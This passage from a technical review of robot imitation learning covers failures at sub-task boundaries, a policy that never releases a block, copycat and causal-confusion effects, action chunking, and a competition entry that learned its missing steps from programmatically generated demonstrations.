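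Single policies did much worse than the chained skills. One cloned from the demonstrations seldom picked up even one part, and the best one trained by practice attached about a fifth of the parts. Training the chained skills took 200 million steps of simulated practice. A cloned policy has no practice phase in which to apply either remedy, but its demonstrators could do something similar. They could widen the start states by recording each sub-task from the disorder that the previous one leaves behind, or narrow the end states by finishing every demonstration with the workspace in the same order. The second option takes less work if the demonstrators can keep it up, because it needs no additional recordings.

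### Generating the missing movements

In *LodeStar*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025) use a computer to generate examples of the boundary between sub-tasks. Their robot hand screws in a light bulb, waters a plant with a spray bottle and transfers liquid with a pipette. They start with a small number of complete human demonstrations, which contain only a few examples of the movements between sub-tasks. A vision-language model writes rules that split each recording into skills and the movements between them, based on how the objects are positioned and which fingertips touch them.

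For each skill, they rebuild the scene in simulation, vary its start and end states, and train the policy until it handles the variations. They then randomly pick an end state of one skill and a start state of the next, and a motion planner computes a path between them. They discard paths that cause a collision or don't reach the chosen start state. Another network learns these joining movements and when to switch to the next skill.

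With the light bulb, the full system succeeded in 10 of 20 real runs, compared with 6 without the learned joining movements and 4 without the simulated variations. With so few runs, the difference between 10 and 6 could easily be chance, though simulated success also fell, from 74% to 62%, when Wan and colleagues removed the joining movements. Simulation was a poor guide to the value of the variations, since the version without them scored highest in simulation, at 91%, but did badly on the real robot.

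Adding human demonstrations helped less than adding generated data. When Wan and colleagues placed the bulb in a wider range of starting positions, a policy trained on 15 real demonstrations succeeded in none of 20 runs, and one trained on 50 succeeded in 4. The full system succeeded in 10 with 15 demonstrations.

### Repairing the boundary during the run

Xu, Shang and Ferrara (2026), in *Don't Drop the BATON*, leave the demonstrations and the trained robot policy unchanged and add a language model that controls when the policy runs. In their system, BATON, the language model writes programs that move the arm through free space, and calls the policy only for delicate contact, such as gripping a handle. At each sub-task boundary, it checks a written condition for starting the next sub-task. If opening a door has left the gripper rotated, BATON turns it back before calling the policy again.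 It also accounts for later steps in the plan. For example, it may choose a grasp on a drawer handle that will leave the handle within reach for closing the drawer later.

BATON learns these conditions by trial and error, one sub-task or boundary at a time. If each sub-task takes five attempts on average, completing four in a single run would take about $5^4 = 625$ attempts. Practising them separately takes about 20, plus some for the boundaries.

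The test used 26 simulated household tasks with three to nine stages each. π0.5, the pretrained policy that did best in Cowling's ball-sorting test, completed 38.7% of the stages but only 21.5% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues take this gap as a sign that tasks fail at the boundaries between stages, but a similar gap would arise if every stage were equally likely to fail. For example, if every task had five stages, each with a 73.5% chance of success, and a run ended at the first failure, the robot would complete about 44% of the stages and 21.5% of the tasks.

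BATON's own results are better evidence. It completed 63.5% of the tasks, while the best earlier method completed 46.1%. A similar system with the same policy and language model, but without the separate practice and the boundary checks, completed 23.1%. BATON has three kinds of check, two at the boundaries and one within a sub-task, just before the policy takes over. Removing one kind reduced completed tasks by about two fifths on average, and the boundary checks mattered more than the one within the sub-task. On a real arm, BATON completed 19 of 40 runs and the similar system completed 11, a difference that could be due to chance.

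Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, BOSS, in which changes in the observed scene at sub-task boundaries cut the success of four policies by 34% to 67%. Using thirty times as many demonstrations did not remove the drop.

### When splitting a task helps

Splitting a task can help despite these difficulties at the boundaries. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) divides each task into an alignment phase, in which the robot positions its gripper relative to the object, and an interaction phase, in which it manipulates the object. With only a few demonstrations per task, this split made learning far more data-efficient than cloning the whole movement with a single policy.

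The program that ran Liang and colleagues' play session benefits from a similar division. It cuts a demonstration where the gripper opens or closes, finds the matching points in the new scene, and shifts the pieces to fit. If the gripper has to shift by $d_1$ at the start of a piece and by $d_2$ at the end, a point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along shifts by $(1-\alpha)d_1 + \alpha d_2$. For example, if the pineapple is 10 cm further right than in the demonstration and the bowl is 4 cm further left, the midpoint of the path between them moves 3 cm to the right. In all 12 test tasks, the program did better with ten demonstrations per task than a Diffusion Policy trained on the same ten.

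Splitting a task saves data because it reduces the number of combinations. If a cup can stand in 20 places and has to go on any of 20 hooks, a policy for the whole task may face 400 combinations, while separate skills for picking up and hanging face 20 each. This works only if hanging the cup doesn't depend on where it was picked up, or if a step between the two skills can remove that dependence. Alignment does this well because it ends with the gripper in a specified pose relative to the object. Where an ordinary controller can reach that pose, the policy has little to learn at the boundary. In block stacking, by contrast, Open-Gripper starts while the arm is holding a block, and no reset of the arm can change that without putting the block down. With many complete demonstrations, splitting should help less, because the recordings cover more of the combinations.

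The results across task groups in Xu and colleagues' benchmark fit this account. On tasks whose stages hardly affect one another, the system without boundary checks completed 75.0% and BATON completed 87.5%. On tasks with drawers and microwaves to open and close, where each stage changes the conditions for the next, they completed 0% and 50.0%. The boundary checks probably don't explain all of the second gap, because the system without them seldom found a working solution to practise from on these long tasks.

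A robot with a split task also has to know when to switch. LodeStar trains a network for this and BATON leaves it to a language model. The simplest solution would be to give one policy a new instruction at each boundary, but instructions have little effect on many policies. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that a typical recording pairs hundreds of images and actions with one sentence, so a network can learn to choose its actions from the images alone. When the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of trials in each of four groups of tasks. *APT* first trains the action-producing part of the network without language, then adds the instructions. Its best version succeeded in between 12% and 62% of trials in the same four groups. These tests change the object and not the sub-task, but a policy that keeps reaching for the old object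 after a new instruction would probably also continue with the old sub-task.

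## A robot that sets the block down and does not let go

A recording of a whole task includes every transition between sub-tasks, but a policy trained on it can still get stuck at one. In *VREgo*, Liuchuan Yu trained a simulated arm on recordings of a person who put a red Lego block on a tray and then set a green cube on top of it. The person let go of the block in all 41 recordings. After training on 40 of them, the arm put the block on the tray in 94 of 100 new layouts, but in 49 of those it then held on to the block until the run ended. It completed both moves in 2 layouts.

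The person wore a virtual-reality headset that filmed the table and tracked the hand. Software removed the person's arm from the images, drew a virtual gripper in its place, and labelled the hand open or closed based on the distance between thumb and index finger. The policy receives the current image, the positions of the objects and the hand, and whether the gripper is open or closed. It predicts an action chunk of 50 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The arm executes the first 8 steps, and then the policy predicts another 50 from a new observation.

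More demonstrations helped only with the first move, putting the block on the tray. The arm did this in 28 layouts with 10 demonstrations, 71 with 20 and 94 with 40, but completed both moves in 0, 3 and 2 layouts, respectively.

An easier task had mostly hidden the problem. The arm only had to put a cube on the tray, and a run counted as a success even if the gripper was still holding the cube at the end. A policy trained on 40 headset recordings succeeded in 67 of 100 layouts, but it opened the gripper itself in only 9 of those 67. In the stacking task, the arm can't fetch the cube until it has released the block, so the run fails if it doesn't let go.

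### A release that is always 48 steps away

To find the cause, Yu took one run and repeated each of the policy's 155 predictions with altered inputs. With the gripper closed, 144 of the 155 predicted chunks did contain the release, always at step 48. The arm never got that far, for the following reason:

1. The block is on the tray, the gripper is closed and the hand is still. The policy predicts a chunk in which the gripper opens at step 48.
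2. The arm executes steps 1 to 8, during which the hand stays still and the gripper stays closed.
3. The policy observes the scene again. Nothing has moved, so its input is the same as before.
4. It predicts the same chunk, and the release is again 48 steps away.

If the first prediction comes at frame 0, the release is due at frame 48. The second prediction, at frame 8, moves the release to frame 56, and the eleventh, at frame 80, moves it to frame 128.

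The robot's hand stays still because of the demonstrations, in which the person typically waited 28 frames, or about a second, between setting an object down and opening the fingers. The policy's input doesn't change during this pause, so the policy has the same trouble that Cowling's Diffusion Policy had with the operator's initial wait. It is unclear why the predicted release came as late as step 48, well beyond the usual length of the pause.

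A policy without memory could still let go if it opened the gripper at random with the right probability. With a 1 in 28 chance at each frame, it would wait 28 frames on average, and the probability that it was still holding the block after 10 seconds would be $(27/28)^{300}$, or about 0.002%. The *VREgo* policy generates each chunk from random noise, but in these tests it used the same noise for every prediction within a run, so an unchanged view always produced the same chunk. Fresh noise for each prediction might have made the arm let go in some runs, although Yu does not report trying it.

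The policy's grasp predictions depended mainly on whether the gripper was already open or closed. When Yu reversed that input, the first predicted grasp state also reversed in 146 of the 155 cases, while blanking out the image did not change it. A typical demonstration has 616 training frames and only four changes of grasp, so a policy that always predicted the current grasp state would be right more than 99% of the time.

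### Rewritten recordings and new rules

Yu first rewrote the recordings and retrained the policy. In the new recordings, the hand is centred over each object it holds, moves straight down before a grasp and moves straight up after a release. Yu also dropped most of the still frames, keeping a frame only if the hand had moved 1.5 mm since the last kept frame, or if the grasp was about to change or had just changed. About 74% of the frames remained. Yu then added rules, one at a time, for how the arm executes the policy's chunks. The table gives outcomes per 100 layouts. Every row except the first is an average over four runs of the whole set with different noise.

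| Version | Both moves completed | Never let go of the block | Let go, never closed again | Closed, but missed the cube | Lifted the cube, did not stack it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 2 | 49 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| Retrained on rewritten recordings | 18.0 | 5.5 | 49.3 | 8.0 | 17.5 |
| + executes through the release | 24.8 | 0 | 12.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 |
| + centres the grasp and waits for the arm | 33.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 14.8 | 42.3 |
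| + centres the cube over the block | 71.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| + extends a reach that stops short | 78.0 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| + approaches from above | 93.8 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Retraining nearly eliminated the cases where the robot never let go of the block. The first rule eliminated the rest by having the arm carry out a chunk until it releases the block, however many steps that takes.

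In the recordings, people also rested between releasing the block and reaching for the cube, and some retrained policies got stuck there. When Yu tried moving each release to the moment the hand came to rest, the policy let go of the block and then hovered over it, because the rest now came after the release. The last rule in the table includes a general way out of such loops, which is to execute 24 steps instead of 8 if the arm hasn't moved since the previous prediction.

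Most of the rise from 24.8 to 93.8 has little to do with letting go of the cube. The open gripper is 9 cm wide, and when it follows the path of a human hand, it often knocks the cube aside before closing on it. Yu had the arm replay the original recorded movements without a policy, and it stacked the cube in only 8 of 41 layouts. A policy that released the cube every time would therefore still have failed often.

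All these results come from simulation, with one person's recordings and one training run for each version of the stacking policy. The explanation of the loop comes from a single run, and several of the rules use exact object positions that a real robot would have to estimate. Because Yu designed the rules by studying failures on the same 100 layouts that produced the scores, 93.8 is probably higher than the policy would score on new layouts. The rewriting steps were also combined in a single retraining, so the figures don't show how much dropping still frames helped. Cowling's ball-sorting test gives clearer evidence about still frames, since removing the initial wait from the recordings was enough to get the arm moving.

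### Copying the previous action

A policy that remembered the last few seconds could tell how long it had been waiting. But memory also makes it easy to predict the expert's next action by repeating the previous one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car waiting at a red light. In the recording, a policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on the frame where the driver sets off. When the policy itself drives, it repeats its own previous action, so it never sets off. Spencer and colleagues give the reverse example of a car that brakes once by mistake, then keeps braking because it has just braked.

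Two successive camera images can reveal the previous action, so the policy need not receive it as a separate input. Wen and colleagues tested for copying in six simulated bodies, using policies that saw the two latest observations. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, first on the expert's runs and then on the cloned policy's. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six cases. The network's error on the clone was about a third of its error on the expert for HalfCheetah, and about a fortieth for the humanoid. Clones that were more predictable relative to the expert earned less reward. Failure may explain some of this, since a body that has fallen over or never starts moving also has predictable actions.

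de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, had already described a more general version of the problem. They imagine a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking in the recordings from the light alone. When it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no reason to start. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to rely on the pedestrian in front of the car, and drives better with less information.

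De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for simple control tasks and Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a number on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Those without the extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the held-out error and the score.

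They also cite other researchers' driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

### Removing the misleading input

de Haan and colleagues try to find out which inputs the expert really responds to. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs,

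$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G),$$

where $X$ is the list of inputs and $G$ a list of ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and sets the others to zero. In the car example, one choice of $G$ keeps the brake light and another hides it. The recordings can't show which is better, so the car has to drive with different choices and compare the rewards. With 30 inputs there are over a billion choices. The method therefore tries a sample and fits a linear formula that estimates how much each input helps or harms. If hiding the brake light tends to raise the reward, the light gets a negative weight and the final policy ignores it.

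When no reward is available, an expert can instead label the states where the different versions of the policy disagree most. This took far fewer labels than DAgger because the expert only has to determine which inputs matter.

Wen and colleagues use only the recordings and assume that the previous action is the misleading input. Their policy first compresses the observations into a short list of numbers, $e_t$. A second network is trained to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$ and the current action $a_t$, while the policy is trained to make that prediction as hard as possible. Removing everything about the previous action from $e_t$ would also remove information the policy needs to choose the current one, since the two are usually the same. Giving the second network $a_t$ avoids this, because hiding what $a_t$ already reveals doesn't make the prediction harder. While the car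 waits at a red light, the current action (brake) largely reveals the previous one (also brake), so training removes little. On the frame where the light turns green, the previous action contains information that the current one doesn't, and training removes that information from $e_t$. Wen and colleagues report significant improvements across their simulated tasks.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a later method that needs neither expert labels nor rewards. It uses the ability to choose a run's starting state to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert, and they demonstrate it on two simple control tasks.

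### A causal error or covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues dispute that these failures are causal errors. In statistics, a *confounder* is a factor that influences two others and so makes them appear related. de Haan and colleagues identify the previous state and action as a confounder, because these influence both what the policy now observes and what the expert now does. To show that the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ are confounded, however, one would have to find that

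$$P(a_t \mid \mathrm{do}(s_t)) \neq P(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(s_t)$ means that an experimenter sets the state instead of merely observing it. Spencer and colleagues found no such difference in the experiments, because the policy could observe all the relevant variables. With unlimited data covering every situation and a flexible enough network, behavioural cloning would then learn the right rule.

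They attribute the problem to limited data or a limited network, which forces the policy to make some errors. These errors are concentrated where the input it relies on most is misleading. This is ordinary covariate shift, except that each error feeds directly into the policy's next input. Plain cloning worked for them on common benchmarks, and also when they repeated experiments by de Haan and colleagues with a different network and more thorough training.

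The two sides largely agree on what happens once the policy acts. De Haan and colleagues also say that a misleading input causes harm through the shift in states, and Wen and colleagues treat that shift as central to copying. They disagree in practice about whether to remove the input or correct for the states the learner visits. In the dashboard example, each stop includes a moment when the driver starts braking and the light is still off. With enough of these moments, a flexible network would learn to attend to the pedestrian, which fits the finding that some policies with the extra input caught up when they had many more demonstrations. Covering the light requires much less data, but someone has to know that the light is the input to cover.

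Spencer and colleagues make an exception for influences that the policy can't observe, which would cause failures even with unlimited data. They object that de Haan and colleagues' remedy then requires an expert, but the version that compares rewards doesn't need one. The pause in *VREgo* is close to this exception because the policy can't observe the person's sense of how long they have waited. More recordings could teach the policy how likely the person is to let go at each frame, but not which frame is right.

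### How many steps to execute before looking again

Executing a long chunk of actions can keep the arm moving past a pause, but the arm can't react to anything new until the next prediction. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested how this trade-off depends on the expert. They trained Diffusion Policies that took only the two latest frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of these the robot executed before the next prediction. The four simulated tasks were attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting a gear, and operating kitchen fittings.

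Policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they executed an intermediate number of actions between observations. Zeng and colleagues then replaced the person with automatic experts, mostly scripted, whose actions depended only on information that the policy also received. In all four tasks, the best policy made a new observation after every action. For the table-leg task, they then added human-like habits to the script, including hidden waits of up to 16 steps and a varying number of attempts at lining up the leg. Executing several actions between observations then worked better again. When a policy trained on this data made a new observation after every action, it often kept lining up the leg without ever grasping or inserting it.

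Longer execution is usually thought to help because it limits compounding error. If that were the main reason, reducing compounding error in other ways should favour shorter execution. Zeng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on the table leg. With 100 demonstrations from the simple script, the policy did best when it executed four actions at a time, so compounding error did matter there. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the advantage only slightly towards shorter execution.

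They also ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, adding 40 corrections per round. The added corrections shifted the preference slightly for the simple script and not noticeably for the script with human-like habits. They fixed missed insertions and similar mistakes, but they came from the same expert and contained the same waits, so the policy still got stuck. Recovery data may therefore not help with a pause if the person correcting the robot pauses too.

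Zeng and colleagues conclude that an expert's dependence on the past matters more than compounding error in their setting. However, they compared the two directly on only one task, and an additional test with noisy demonstrations was inconclusive. Compounding error was still important at 100 demonstrations, so it may have played a larger part in *VREgo*, which used 40.

The result also conflicts with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which longer execution helped even though the expert's actions depended only on the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been too little training data or the way runs were selected. The expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and the dataset kept only the successful runs. Keeping only successes can make the actions in the dataset depend on the past even if the expert's own rule doesn't.

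### Longer memory and delayed action

If the problem is missing history, a policy with a longer memory should do well without executing many actions at a time. Zeng and colleagues found this in all four simulated tasks. For the table leg, policies that saw 16 or 20 frames did best when they executed only one or two actions at a time. They also tested two tasks on real robots, tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag. The table shows some of the success rates, each from 20 trials.

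| Frames the policy saw | Actions executed at a time | One pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 75% | 75% |

The differences between the best policy with 2 frames and the best with 8 could be chance, but the best number of actions fell from eight to two in both tasks. Long histories now do less harm than in the earlier copying experiments, which Zeng and colleagues credit to larger datasets and better networks. In one version of the pushing task, however, success still fell substantially as the history grew, and they suspect causal confusion.

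Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, also find that human actions depend on the past. On 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, an observation from 10 steps earlier predicted the person's action better than the current one did. That shouldn't happen if people responded only to what they saw at that moment.

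The policies did not need to carry out whole chunks on these tasks. Lazzati and colleagues ran the same trained policies with a delay, so that each action came from a new prediction based on an observation several steps old, and the policies succeeded at least as often as with chunks. In other settings a fixed delay was not enough, but a random one matched the performance of chunks. They attribute this to an averaging effect, because a policy that has learned to predict from observations of many different ages behaves like a group of policies. They also give more weight to compounding error than Zeng and colleagues do, because acting on older observations reduced it.

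A delay could in principle also have ended the loop in *VREgo*. Suppose the arm had always executed step 48 of the chunk predicted 47 steps earlier. It would have opened the gripper, but it would also have reacted to everything else more than a second and a half late.

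## A robot competition whose demonstrations skipped required steps

An expert demonstration can complete a task but skip a step that counts towards the learner's score, as happened in the RoboEval challenge, a 2026 competition at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). In one task, two simulated robot arms stack one block on another, and part of the score is for holding both blocks at once. The organisers supplied 141 human demonstrations of this task. The blocks ended up stacked in 135, but only one demonstration earned credit for every step. In nearly all the others, the demonstrator used one arm to lift a block and put it on the other block, which stayed on the table.

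*Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the winning entry. The entry started from the human demonstrations, improved through practice, and learned the missing steps from new demonstrations that computer programs generated.

### Success and stages

The challenge uses a benchmark that Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, introduced with more than 3,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the arms in virtual reality. It has eight tasks, and every policy attempts each of them in 50 randomly generated layouts. Software records whether a run succeeds and which *stages* it reaches. Block stacking has three stages, which are grasping one block, grasping the other as well, and stacking them. The outcome score for a task is

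$$O = 0.7 \times \text{success rate} + 0.3 \times \text{average share of stages reached}.$$

The full score also depends on how the arms move:

$$\text{score} = 0.4\,O + O\,(0.3\,S + 0.2\,E + 0.1\,C).$$

$S$ stands for safety (few collisions, few slips and smooth movement), $E$ for efficiency (short paths and little time), and $C$ for coordination between the arms. Each is an average of scores on several measurements. If $r$ is the median value in the successful human demonstrations and $v$ is the policy's average, the score is 1 when $v \le r$ and $(r+c)/(v+c)$ otherwise, where $c$ is normally a tenth of $r$. A policy whose average path is twice as long as the human median therefore scores 0.52 for path length, and any average at or below the median scores 1.

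A policy that moves at least as well as the demonstrators has $S = E = C = 1$, so its score equals $O$. If it stacks the blocks every time but never holds the second one, it reaches two of the three stages and scores $0.7 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.9$. It can't earn the missing credit by picking up the second block afterwards, because the run ends as soon as the blocks are stacked.

### What the demonstrators did

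Larchenko replayed all the demonstrations of the eight task versions used in the challenge. The table's last column gives the score the recordings would have earned as a competition entry.

| Task | Demonstrations | Succeeded | Reached every stage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiftPot | 77 | 72 | 68 | 0.914 |
| LiftTray | 154 | 100 | 100 | 0.698 |
| StackTwoBlocks | 141 | 135 | 1 | 0.830 |
| StackSingleBookShelf | 73 | 66 | 66 | 0.909 |
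| CubeHandover | 101 | 98 | 98 | 0.938 |
| PackBox | 99 | 98 | 2 | 0.850 |
| PickSingleBookFromTable | 92 | 83 | 83 | 0.882 |
| RotateValve | 115 | 115 | 115 | 0.981 |

In PackBox, the arms have to close the two flaps of a box. The score includes credit for holding each flap with the fingers, but the demonstrators pushed the flaps over and pressed them down instead. As in StackTwoBlocks, the success criterion depends only on the final state, so nearly every recording passes.

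LiftTray has a different fault. In 54 of the 154 demonstrations, both hands hold the tray, but the recording stops when the tray is about 1 cm above the table, short of the 2.3 cm the task requires. The other 100 demonstrations show the whole lift, so the policy still has examples of the final part, though about a third fewer than it should have. Larchenko recommends recording for another second or two after the task is complete.

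The smaller faults include two CubeHandover demonstrations in which nothing moves for the first 20 to 25 seconds, although the whole run is allowed only 20 seconds. A shorter wait of the same kind kept Cowling's robot arm from starting. In one StackSingleBookShelf recording, the book stays on the counter while the empty hand moves to the shelf.

The demonstrators may not have known about the extra stages. Wang and colleagues list the skill in PackBox as pushing, which is what the demonstrators did. Larchenko finds both requirements artificial and doubts that a person would choose to stack blocks or close a box this way. The recordings therefore lack stages that the score requires, but they may still be complete examples of how to do the task.

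The organisers, Wang and colleagues, call the recordings high-quality expert demonstrations. The current version of their paper reports that successful demonstrations reach every stage in both StackTwoBlocks and PackBox. This conflicts with Larchenko's replay, and they don't explain why. The stage definitions may have changed between the paper and the challenge.

An earlier version of the paper reports that policies trained on the demonstrations tended to fail at grasping the second block. It takes failures that cluster at certain steps as a sign that those steps are harder, and suggests collecting more data for them. If Larchenko's counts also apply to those experiments, the policies had almost no examples of that grasp, so their failures are weak evidence of how hard it is.

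### Why practice did not find the missing steps

Larchenko began with π0.5, the pretrained policy from Cowling's ball-sorting test, and a training loop developed for a clothes-folding competition and described in *Learning to Fold* (2026). The policy learns from the demonstrations and then practises in simulation, with 2,000 runs per cycle. The competition score itself serves as the reward. An extra part of the network predicts how each run will turn out, which makes it possible to calculate an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse things went after an action than the network had expected:

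$$A_t = \sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k\left[r_{t+k} + \alpha\left(\hat V_{t+k+1} - \hat V_{t+k}\right)\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the change in score at step $t$, plus a small bonus for progress, and $\hat V_t$ is the network's prediction of the result. The factor $\alpha$ is smaller when these predictions have been less reliable. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and 20 steps per second, the weight on later events halves about every two-thirds of a second.

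Training draws recorded steps with a probability proportional to $e^{A}$, where the advantage $A$ is limited to between −2 and 2, so the best steps appear about 55 times as often as the worst. It also applies a version of RECAP, a form of *advantage-conditioned training*, which gives the policy an extra input that is usually on for steps with a positive advantage and always off for steps with a negative one. The policy thereby learns both its typical behavior and its behavior when things go well. During a test, the program turns the input on and amplifies its effect on the policy's actions.

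Both methods favour good behaviour that the data already contain, so they can't favour holding the second block if no run does so, just as ALICE's reweighting can't help with a state that has no examples. The one complete demonstration was unlikely to change this, because the loop gives older data less weight as new runs arrive.

New behaviour has to come from exploration. In each practice run, the program varies about 20 settings, including how random the actions are, how fast they are executed and how many the arms carry out before the next prediction. It then favours values that have led to high scores. This works well for finding faster and smoother versions of a known movement. Early in training, for instance, the program favoured speeds of 1.5 to 3.9 times normal, because the policy moved more slowly than the demonstrators. As the policy learned the right pace, the favoured speed returned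 to about normal.

Holding both blocks requires the idle arm to move to the second block, line up with it, close its gripper and lift. Suppose, as a made-up example, that this takes five unusual action chunks in a row, each with a 1% chance. The probability of the whole sequence is then $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. The policy made about 240,000 practice runs during the competition, roughly 30,000 per task, so the chance of the sequence occurring even once in the runs for this task would be about three in a million.

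If the idle arm moves halfway to the second block and stops, the run still earns no credit for the stage, and the extra movement can lower its efficiency score. Ablett and colleagues' arm had a similar problem when it hovered over the green block.

### Demonstrations written as programs

To supply the missing behaviour, Larchenko wrote a program for each task that reads the objects' exact positions from the simulator and uses them to steer the arms. The arms hold both blocks at once and press the flaps down with closed fingers. The rules forbid a policy from using exact object positions in the competition, but they allow competitors to use them to generate training data.

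Claude Code, an AI coding agent, helped write the programs. It did a few hundred test runs, checked which stages and measurements lost points, changed the strategy and tried again. The finished programs earned full credit for success and stages in more than 99.5% of runs. Larchenko also fitted the programs to the scoring details. In PackBox, for example, the scoring software counts a lost hold as a slip unless the gripper is opening, so the program opens the fingers as it lifts them off a flap.

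The program varies its speed, grasp points and pauses from run to run so that the policy doesn't learn a rigid routine, and it tries again if a grasp misses. Its decisions depend on where the objects are, which the policy has to work out from camera images. During training on these runs, Larchenko often hid the arms' joint readings so that the policy couldn't simply infer the next movement from the current pose.

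Each cycle added 500 to 1,000 of these generated demonstrations per task. They were given a high advantage and a large weight because the policy had already learned the human demonstrators' style and had to change it. The policy's score dropped at first, then stayed level for a while before rising. Larchenko suspects that training on generated demonstrations from the start would have required far fewer of them. About 200,000 were generated in total, and many were later discarded because of errors or changes to the programs.

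### Starting again from a failure

The scripted demonstrations begin from the normal starting layout, so they contain few of the situations that the policy's own mistakes create. Larchenko added recovery data to cover these situations. When a run failed or missed a stage, the simulator returned to the failure, to two seconds before it, or to the last peak in the network's predicted result. The policy tried to continue from there, and then the scripted program tried. Larchenko kept for training only the continuations that earned full credit, about 100 per cycle.

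This resembles the human corrections in HG-DAgger, but a program takes over from the policy, and danger doesn't have to be detected in time because the simulator can return to an earlier state. *Online Policy Improvement via Reliable Critics and Deployment-Aligned Data* (Lin, 2026) also starts recovery runs from states the policy reaches, and completes them with separately trained controllers, including on real robots.

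Recovery runs made up between 1% and 2% of the new runs in a cycle, which also produced 2,000 ordinary practice runs and 4,000 to 8,000 scripted demonstrations. The recovery runs apparently didn't preserve everything the policy had learned. Larchenko noticed that after the switch to scripted data, the policy had lost some of its ability to grasp again or retry, which it had learned from its own untidy runs. The loss wasn't measured, but it fits Lynch and colleagues' view that recordings that include mistakes can teach recovery.

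### How much the new data contributed

The work took about nine days, and the score rose as follows.

| Point in the work | Score | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, replayed | 0.875 | The recordings |
| Practice starting from the human demonstrations | 0.85 | Practice runs with varying settings |
| Scripted demonstrations and recovery data added | About 0.97 | Practice runs with varying settings |
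| Best single network, with its own tuned settings | 0.981 | 500 new layouts per task |
| Average of two networks, after further tuning | 0.990 | Another 500 new layouts per task |

The last step used no new data. Larchenko stopped training, averaged the weights of two saved versions of the network and searched for the best settings for each task. Larchenko adopted a change only if it again improved results on layouts that had not been used to choose it. Part of the rise from 0.97 to 0.981 comes from a change in measurement, because the practice runs deliberately included poor settings as well as good ones.

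The remaining rise, from 0.85 to 0.97, happened while the data changed, but the policy also kept training. Partway through, Larchenko replaced one graphics processor with eight newer ones and trained on larger batches. The score was still going up when the scripted demonstrations were introduced, and no comparison run continued without them. The recovery data have no separate score.

The scoring formula gives an idea of how much the missing steps could have cost. Suppose a policy does everything perfectly except that it never holds the second block or either of the flaps. It scores 0.90 on StackTwoBlocks and, with three of five stages, 0.88 on PackBox. Its average over the eight tasks is

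$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 0.90 + 0.88}{8} \approx 0.973.$$

Learning the missing holds can therefore account for only about 0.03 of the 0.12 rise. The rest must have come from fewer failures and better movement. There was plenty of room for both, since when Wang and colleagues trained four policies on the human demonstrations without any practice, the best succeeded in only 39.7% of runs across all versions of the tasks. The scripted demonstrations probably also contributed to these improvements, because they showed complete lifts and clean grasps, but further practice could have contributed too.

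The stage counts are better evidence for the effect of the scripted demonstrations. In tests of the final policy, 99.4% of StackTwoBlocks runs and 99.0% of PackBox runs succeeded with every stage reached, compared with 1 of 141 and 2 of 99 human demonstrations. The report doesn't give the counts from just before the scripted data was added, so the policy may already have been completing the missing steps occasionally through practice. But practice seems unlikely to have made those steps routine so quickly without examples.

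A competitor's account of why an entry won deserves more caution than the entry's score, which others can check. The organisers ran the three leading entries on 1,000 unpublished layouts per task. Larchenko's entry scored 0.988, close to the 0.990 in the competitor's own tests, and succeeded in 99.3% of runs. The other two scored 0.982 and 0.978. Both scores are above 0.973, so those policies must also have performed at least some of the holds that the human demonstrations lack, but the published results don't show how the policies learned them. The winning entry's code and trained network are public, so other researchers could repeat the training with one kind of data left out.

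The incomplete demonstrations still affected the winning score because they set the efficiency standard for StackTwoBlocks. The median demonstrated path was 0.80 metres, since most demonstrators used only one arm. The winning policy held both blocks and needed 1.06 metres, for a path-length score of $(0.80+0.08)/(1.06+0.08) \approx 0.77$. The extra stage was worthwhile because it added 0.10 to the task's score, while the lower efficiency subtracted about 0.016. Larchenko proposes calculating the human standard only from demonstrations that reach every stage. That would leave only one recording of StackTwoBlocks, so the organisers would first have to record the task again.

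## One starting layout, or an uneven mixture of demonstrations

Demonstrations can show every step of a task without making clear what the demonstrator was trying to do. If a person always pushes the red block out of the left-hand square, the recordings don't show whether the colour or the square matters. Recordings can also include every relevant situation but too few examples of some, or mix demonstrations from people who do the same task in different ways.

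### One layout, several possible intentions

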